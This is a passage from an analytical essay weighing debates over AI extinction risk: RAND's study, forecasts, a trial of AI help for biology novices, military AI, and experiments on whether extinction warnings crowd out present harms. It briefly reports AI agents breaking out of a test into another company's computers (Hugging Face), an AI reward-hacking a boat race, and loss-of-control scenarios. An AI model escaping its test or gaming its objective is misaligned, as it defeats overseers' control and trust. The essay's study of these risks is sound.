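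The reply is right that Vermeer's team studied only extinction and not a permanent loss of control. Other work at RAND does deal with control. Alvin Moon, the mathematician on the team, has since modelled how people might gradually lose the capacity to make their own choices, as his colleague Benjamin Boudreaux explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) discusses emergency plans for an AI that its overseers can't restrain. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) reports on exercises about a robot insurgency. RAND would be unlikely to publish this work if it thought the whole subject was science fiction.

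Vermeer opposes stopping AI development. He argues that people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". This doesn't follow from the study, which didn't measure the benefits or estimate the probability of extinction. His other advice is easier to accept because fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better disease surveillance would help even if AI never became dangerous. He thinks AI safety research would also reduce lesser and more certain harms.

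### Forecasts, prophecies and survivors

Vermeer called extinction forecasts prophecies in the 2026 remark that Hiltzik quoted. He was objecting that people present untestable assumptions as quantitative forecasts by qualified experts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* similarly argues that no validated method supports the figures. Its authors favour numerical forecasts in general, and one of them advises a panel that collects forecasts about AI.

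The Observatory had partly conceded Vermeer's point a year before he made it, writing that "number crunching would do little to either prove or disprove such a scenario". Soares goes further and treats the details as unimportant. He told CNN that he worries about an AI that "does not need to take our nukes" because it could start from almost nothing and invent something better. Guarding nuclear weapons doesn't refute his argument, but the argument also gives us no way to tell a 10 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent one. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, called such arguments "handwaving". He said they were fine in conversation, but laws need a chain of physical evidence.

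Vermeer's list of four capabilities suggests what evidence to look for. The fourth, operating without human maintenance, is the easiest to observe because power stations and data centres still need people to repair them. Soares worries about robots that could build factories and more robots. If such robots began to maintain a data centre without human help, one of the main obstacles to extinction that RAND identified would be weaker. Musk wants to build these robots but has repeatedly missed his own schedule so far.

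Forecasters can also test themselves on smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. We will find out whether they are right about the smaller losses, but the largest disasters may have different causes.

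People also use "doom" to mean different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that a group of 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and other experts gave a 2.1 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century, but only a 0.38 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. Taken at face value, these figures imply that more than four in five such catastrophes would leave survivors.

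At today's population, their 0.38 per cent chance of extinction equals about 32 million expected deaths. The other 1.72 per cent is the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 830 million people but not everyone, which adds at least 14 million expected deaths. So a government that thought extinction impossible would still have good reason to prevent such a catastrophe.

The number of lethal doses is a very poor guide to how many people an attack would kill, but writers sometimes infer one from the other. Broad and Metz write in *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times story, that a small quantity of anthrax could end human life "if suitably distributed". Nobody could distribute it that way, and anthrax rarely passes from one person to another.

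### Beginners in a laboratory

Many critics accept that AI could contribute to mass death. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball grants that people with bad intentions might use AI to help make bioweapons, though he says this "could be hard to implement in practice". Jeff Alstott of RAND said in its *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) that the return of smallpox keeps him up at night. Both men blame the people who would misuse the technology, but they differ over how likely such misuse is, which depends largely on what stops people now.

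Alstott thinks the barriers to bioweapons have historically been information and knowledge, which AI can supply. Xing gives more weight to laboratory skill and the laws that control supplies. He points out that instructions for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but such weapons are rare.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this disagreement in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher, and had to work out which materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models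 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The available models included o3, which had beaten most experts at virology troubleshooting. Evidently, a model's skill on a written test doesn't directly give beginners practical skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

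Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that far more people would finish, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. So few succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

Imagine a reader who thinks it equally likely that AI has no effect and that it doubles the odds. A result with no significant difference would turn up about 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 64 per cent in the second. Seeing it should lower her confidence in the doubling from 50 per cent to

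0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40, or 40 per cent.

If she had been wondering about a tripling, which the trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting, her confidence in it should fall to about 22 per cent. So the trial is fair evidence against a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence about a moderate one.

Other results in the same trial suggest a moderate effect. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group, and that group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the main one, so it is less reliable than a planned analysis.

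The models are also out of date. Most came out before the trial began in June 2025, and GPT-5 came out only towards the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because later models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. But they also supplied the materials and simplified some of the work, so a real attacker would face obstacles their participants didn't, including the controls on supplies that Xing describes.

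The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, partly funded the trial. It had one representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. The result would have done little to help a company advertise how dangerous its models were.

Anthropic's statements concern more capable people and newer models. In June 2026 its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The claim of uplift is consistent with the trial, because a trained team can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which the beginners often couldn't. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement as they can check a published trial.

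In September Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models for research that could lead to biological weapons. One request was for help with a proposal to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines. The case shows that some scientists take these questions to a chatbot, but not whether this scientist meant harm or would have received a useful answer.

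Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Broad and Metz that he would worry far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping. That is a reasonable view of AI takeover, but it leaves out the risk that AI could help someone make the virus.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear warnings

Both sides also tend to treat several military uses of AI as one. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a scholarly chapter on catastrophic risk, examines both autonomous weapons and the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

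An autonomous weapon picks and attacks targets without a person approving each one. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones the year before. The panel described them as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not make clear whether the drones chose any of their own targets in that fighting. Such weapons could kill a great many people. To cause extinction, they would have to reach the last survivors, as a pathogen would, and somebody would have to keep building, fueling and repairing them until they did.

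Software that recommends targets to people is different. Hiltzik writes that the American military relied on AI to identify a target in Iran that turned out to be a primary school, and that the bombing killed as many as 180 people, most of them girls. He blames the humans who made the decision. The admiral he quotes doesn't confirm what the software did in this case, saying only that people make the final decisions and that AI can do hours or days of work in seconds. If Hiltzik's account is right, human approval didn't stop the military from acting on a bad recommendation.

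No government is known to have let AI decide on a nuclear launch. The best-documented warning comes from an older automated system, a Soviet satellite system that reported incoming American missiles in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The system wasn't AI in today's sense, but it gave a human false technical data about an attack, which is one of the ways RAND's researchers think an AI could cause a nuclear war.

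Herbert Lin, who studies nuclear risk at Stanford University, told CNN that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons or even worry about them. He accepts that AI makes some of the dangers worse, but thinks the main risk still comes from the weapons themselves. Governments could reduce that risk by having fewer weapons, as Vermeer recommends, and by giving an officer in Petrov's position more time to question a computer warning.

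## Experiments on whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Lin's complaint that few people in AI worry about nuclear weapons is a mild version of the crowding-out charge. In experiments with about 10,800 people, two political scientists found little sign that extinction warnings make people worry less about present harms. Much less research exists on whether the warnings take airtime, money or legislators' time away from those harms.

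### The charge before and after ChatGPT

The charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms is at least ten years old. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to a 2016 Nature article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written wonderful stories about superintelligence, which made the subject easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk might lie elsewhere. Oxford Internet Institute professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) responded to Hinton's May 2023 warnings by asking readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems.

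Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made the best-known version of the argument that extinction warnings crowd out present harms. Published in June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, it compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that countries that believe AI is all-powerful will race to build it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the talk lets executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

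Only the complaint about executives is about crowding out. Nature's first argument gives AI-risk advocates a reason to worry too, because a government that is racing to build AI will neglect the risk of extinction as well as the risk of bias. *Big bang, low bar*, a published reply to the editorial, objects to setting aside the question of extinction. Its title refers to the principle that a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

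Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues made the fullest argument that extinction warnings crowd out present harms in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. Three of the four were from Montreal universities and one was a vice-president at Google. They argue that because governments pass only so many laws a year, and academics and funders have limits too, making extinction a global priority must take something away from work on surveillance, biased decisions or jobs. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, which makes sense if the aim is to stop an AI from escaping human control but could make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies. Jack Stilgoe applies similar reasoning to legislators when he objects to regulating "a future fantasy".

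Richards and colleagues write that prioritising existential risk may weaken our ability to deal with known harms, and add, "The converse is not true." This is the weakest part of their essay, because if attention is finite, an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. They could reply that solving today's problems helps to prevent later ones, but they also concede that some research into existential risk has immediate benefits, such as better ways to detect manipulative behaviour in AI systems. Work on either problem can therefore help with the other, and may also take attention from it.

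Advocates replied that people can discuss both extinction risks and present harms. Brauner and Chan made this case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time in August 2023. An experiment can test whether people do keep both in mind.

### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their predictions in advance, so they couldn't choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

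Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

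Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be able to cause, the problem. "Likelihood" meant the chance that it would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. The table shows the scores of the group that read about existential risk minus those of the control group.

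| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Share of the scale's range | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 7.0% | below 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 6.3% | 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 3.4% | 0.25 |
| Capability: immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 4.5% | below 0.01 |
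| Capability: immediate risks | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 3.0% | 0.22 |
| Capability: immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 1.6% | 0.56 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 4.0% | 0.37 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.8% | 0.71 |
| Impact: immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 4.7% | 0.051 |
| Impact: immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 1.2% | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would have passed by chance alone (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The adjusted P values allow for this.

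Six of the seven numbers for immediate risks are positive, but they should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people from those risks. Most of the six are too small to distinguish from zero, though the February result suggests that frightening headlines may make people slightly more worried about AI in general. In the June experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

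The exception is the May experiment, where ratings of impact fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed the adjusted threshold for significance. A critic would predict this drop, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity may still expect AI to spread misinformation but think it matters less. The larger June experiment found a small rise instead. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so the true effect in June could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40. A drop as large as May's is well outside that range.

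The June experiment wasn't an exact repeat of the May one. Half of the May participants were British. Each person in May also rated only one statement of each kind, while people in June rated all the statements. A critic could fairly ask for another experiment on impact in Britain. No outside team appears to have repeated the study.

### Five headlines and a free opinion

The experiments show that reading a few extinction headlines doesn't, on average, make people less worried about present harms, but they can't show how years of such headlines affect people. By February 2024 the control group had lived through almost a year of news about the pause letter and the extinction statement, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many.

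The comparison with a control group that read nothing also does not account for one newspaper story displacing another. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about a biased welfare algorithm, so readers never learn about the algorithm. Comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate risks would give an estimate of that loss. If the second group were more worried about present harms, replacing stories about immediate risks with stories about extinction would leave readers less worried about those harms than they would otherwise have been, even though the extinction stories themselves did not reduce anyone's concern.

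Participants can also rate every risk as serious without having to choose between them, whereas ministers have limited time and must decide which bills to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi partly dealt with this by asking some participants to rank the risks, and they report that bias, misinformation and job losses remained the top priorities. They also measured support for a petition on responsible AI and how important people thought other social issues were. That last measure comes closest to testing Warren's claim that extinction talk displaces concern about global warming and famine, but the published article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact.

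Hoes announced the result on social media by saying that existential risks "do **not** distract from immediate harms". In the University of Zurich's press release she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is closer to what the experiments can support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats the matter as settled and calls the claim of distraction "simply" untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the result better, saying that it counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, choice of experts and regulation. It sets the experiment beside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

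A later study suggests that advocates have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that the public becomes more concerned about AI when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that extinction warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the marketers who found that the public ranked existential risk last, so they are advising their own side. If advocates take the advice, their campaigns will give present harms more publicity. Critics might still object, because a campaign that uses job losses to recruit people for another cause may do little for those who lose their jobs.

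### Airtime

*The AI technopanic and its effects* claims that existential risk gets most of the attention in coverage of AI and that scare tactics "crowd out" reasoned deliberation. Ball makes a similar complaint about who gets interviewed. But no one seems to have published a count of stories and quoted experts from before the 2023 statement to the autumn of 2026. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins to support the view that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential themes. That finding doesn't show whether editors ran fewer stories about bias or fraud.

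Warnings of extinction made the news in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it". Axios compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Inside an AI company, such a number can be shorthand for great uncertainty, but most other people hear a safety alarm. Such a story will attract readers, but one week in September is a poor sample of three years' coverage.

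Anyone who does count stories about present harms will have to decide whether to measure their number or their share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper published 100 stories about AI a month in 2022, 40 of them on present harms, and now publishes 300, 90 of them on present harms. The share has fallen from 40 per cent to 30, which a critic could call crowding out, but the number has more than doubled. If extinction stories brought AI to the front page, they may have increased coverage of bias and fraud. Richards and colleagues grant that talk of a rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety.

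The choice of experts is just as hard to interpret. Richards and colleagues note that leading researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias, signed neither of the 2023 appeals, and they regret the loss of those researchers' input. But some of those researchers had publicly rejected the appeals, so a missing signature may mean that someone refused to sign, not that nobody asked. Guest lists from news programmes would be better evidence, especially if researchers also recorded who had declined invitations.

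### Money

Marcus's estimate that the advocates have perhaps a billion dollars in funding is plausible, but nobody seems to have published accounts that would confirm it. The total also depends heavily on what one includes. Adding the safety teams at AI companies and the government institutes that test models could raise it well above a billion, while counting only charities that campaign about extinction would give much less.

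A total for present harms would be even harder to work out. It might include university centres for AI ethics, lawsuits over biased welfare software, bank fraud departments and the staff who remove deepfakes from social media. Some projects would count toward both totals. For example, a method for detecting when a chatbot manipulates its users would help against today's scams, and also against a takeover if it still worked on a far more capable system.

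Even an accurate comparison wouldn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. Many of the early donors were effective altruists, who might well have bought more malaria nets if they hadn't come to worry about AI. In that case, spending on existential risk took money from malaria prevention, not from research on biased algorithms. That may be a more serious objection than the one critics usually make. The clearest evidence of crowding out would be a foundation that used to pay for research on bias and moved its grants to existential risk after 2023.

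Both groups of researchers have little money compared with the companies they study. Marcus's billion is about a seven-hundredth of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. A small levy on that spending could pay for both kinds of research many times over.

### Law

Critics can point to politicians who have repeated the warnings. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology at universities in Switzerland and Germany, note that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, echoed the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also describe SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The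 bill fits Stilgoe's description unusually well, but it did not become law. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

Some of the evidence from Bareis and colleagues is weaker. They write that Vice-President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen is well known for dismissing extinction warnings and opposing attempts to slow AI down, and the Trump administration has tried to remove regulations. Those ties are better evidence of resistance to AI laws of every kind.

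Europe is a more useful case because it has a major law about present harms. Nature's editorial itself reported that the European Parliament had approved the AI Act that June, including a ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. Legislators were advancing the act in the same weeks that extinction warnings were widely covered in the news, and it became law the following year, after von der Leyen's speech.

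In July 2026 the European Union postponed part of its AI Act. The duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring and lending, will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, so it delayed some protections against present harms and added others. New York completed its RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic could evidently address more than one kind of danger in the same year.

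The delay to the European duties took effect six weeks before Coxon's post, so that autumn's extinction coverage can't have caused it. The delay also has more ordinary explanations, including companies' complaints about cost and fear of falling behind America and China. Extinction warnings could still crowd out present harms in law-making, since the duties might have kept their original dates if nobody had mentioned extinction.

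The British Parliament has heard from both sides. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and AI-risk advocate, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it faced the hard job of separating "mundane issues" such as privacy, algorithmic bias and unemployment from "bigger issues" such as existential risk. Critics have good reason to object to the word "mundane", since losing a job to a biased program is a serious harm. But the committee doesn't seem to have neglected such harms, because in September 2026 it called for a broad AI bill to deal with risks to human rights. The House of Lords had earlier sided more explicitly with the critics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but also that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out.

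### What AI researchers worry about most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), Stilgoe and four colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One open-ended question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into categories. Malicious use accounted for 10.6 per cent of answers, other misuse for 9.9, misinformation for 8.8 and jobs for 7.1. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, less than hype at 5.1.

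The 3.4 per cent depends partly on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) separately. One answer under safety was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) With the original 3.4 per cent, the five categories total at most 12 per cent, since some answers carried more than one label. That would be slightly more than malicious use, but the misuse categories could be combined in the same way, and they total nearly a quarter.

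The question also covered only each respondent's chief worry. A researcher could think AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, find that alarming, and still write "misinformation" because it is happening now. So Karanam, a member of the survey team, goes too far with the subtitle of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, "Our survey suggests not". The team never asked respondents whether extinction concerned them.

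The rival survey, by AI Impacts, an organisation that focuses on existential risk, has the opposite problem. In 2023 it asked 2,778 researchers to estimate the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In an earlier survey with the same lead author, Katja Grace, the median answer was 5 per cent, according to Hoes and Gilardi. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a number hides respondents' uncertainty and treats them as forecasters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints from AI researchers and notes that Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, partly funded AI Impacts. Both survey teams had known positions, and each asked the kind of question that suited its own. Their findings are still compatible, because most researchers could give extinction a small but serious probability while worrying more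 about something else.

Both surveys are also old for this subject. University College London collected its answers in June and July 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. About 5 per cent of the people it contacted finished the questionnaire, and 77 per cent of those in the final sample worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion inside the leading companies. Among respondents who thought AGI inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Respondents who have since become convinced that AGI is coming may now answer differently.

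O'Donovan and colleagues think their results show that a few powerful voices have distorted the public debate, and the gap between the headlines and the 3.4 per cent supports that. But the survey fits poorly with the claim that extinction warnings crowd out other concerns. Researchers had heard those warnings for more than a year, probably more often than anyone else, and most still named a more immediate concern. When the team offered a list of possible harms, researchers picked the same top three as the British public had in 2023: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime.

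### Two reviews of the scholarship

Critics also say that the warnings have lowered the quality of scientific debate. Bareis and colleagues looked for evidence of this in peer-reviewed work by searching two large databases in September 2024. The search returned 233 results, and 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. They found that many of these papers compared machines with people, treated consciousness as something AI would acquire in time, or calculated probabilities for events that nobody knows how to model. Hardly any discussed the chips, electricity, investment and politics that AI depends on.

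These are useful criticisms, and the neglect of chips and electricity is surprising given how much Hossenfelder and Aschenbrenner said about them. But Bareis and colleagues selected papers because they were mainly about existential risk, so they can't show whether such papers displaced others. To find out, they would have needed to count articles on bias or surveillance in the same journals over the same years. They also acknowledge that critics seem to publish in places their databases don't cover, so their sample leaves out much of the other side of the debate.

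Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, published a separate critique in the Journal of Cyber Policy in late 2025. He argues that general intelligence in machines is a flawed idea and that people wrongly project human traits onto software. *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024), from the Internet Governance Project, describes an earlier version of the critique as the first systematic evaluation of the assumptions behind fears of AGI. That description is generous, and Mueller directs the institute. He also says, in a Georgia Tech account of his work, that an AI in a data centre would need its own robots, power and infrastructure to escape human control, which agrees with the RAND study.

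Mueller's main example is a computer game in which an AI was supposed to win a boat race. It found it could score more points by going in circles, so it never tried to finish. Mueller regards this as a flaw in the scoring that programmers can fix, and compares it to companies finding loopholes in regulations. Advocates use similar stories to show how a machine can follow its instructions and still do something nobody wanted. The two sides disagree about whether people will notice in time. The boat's circling was easy to see, but OpenAI failed to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face in time.

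Mueller wants legislators to regulate AI by use, applying copyright law to training data and having the Food and Drug Administration oversee medical uses. This would help with many present harms, since existing agencies already know their subjects. It is less clear which agency would be responsible for an AI agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers.
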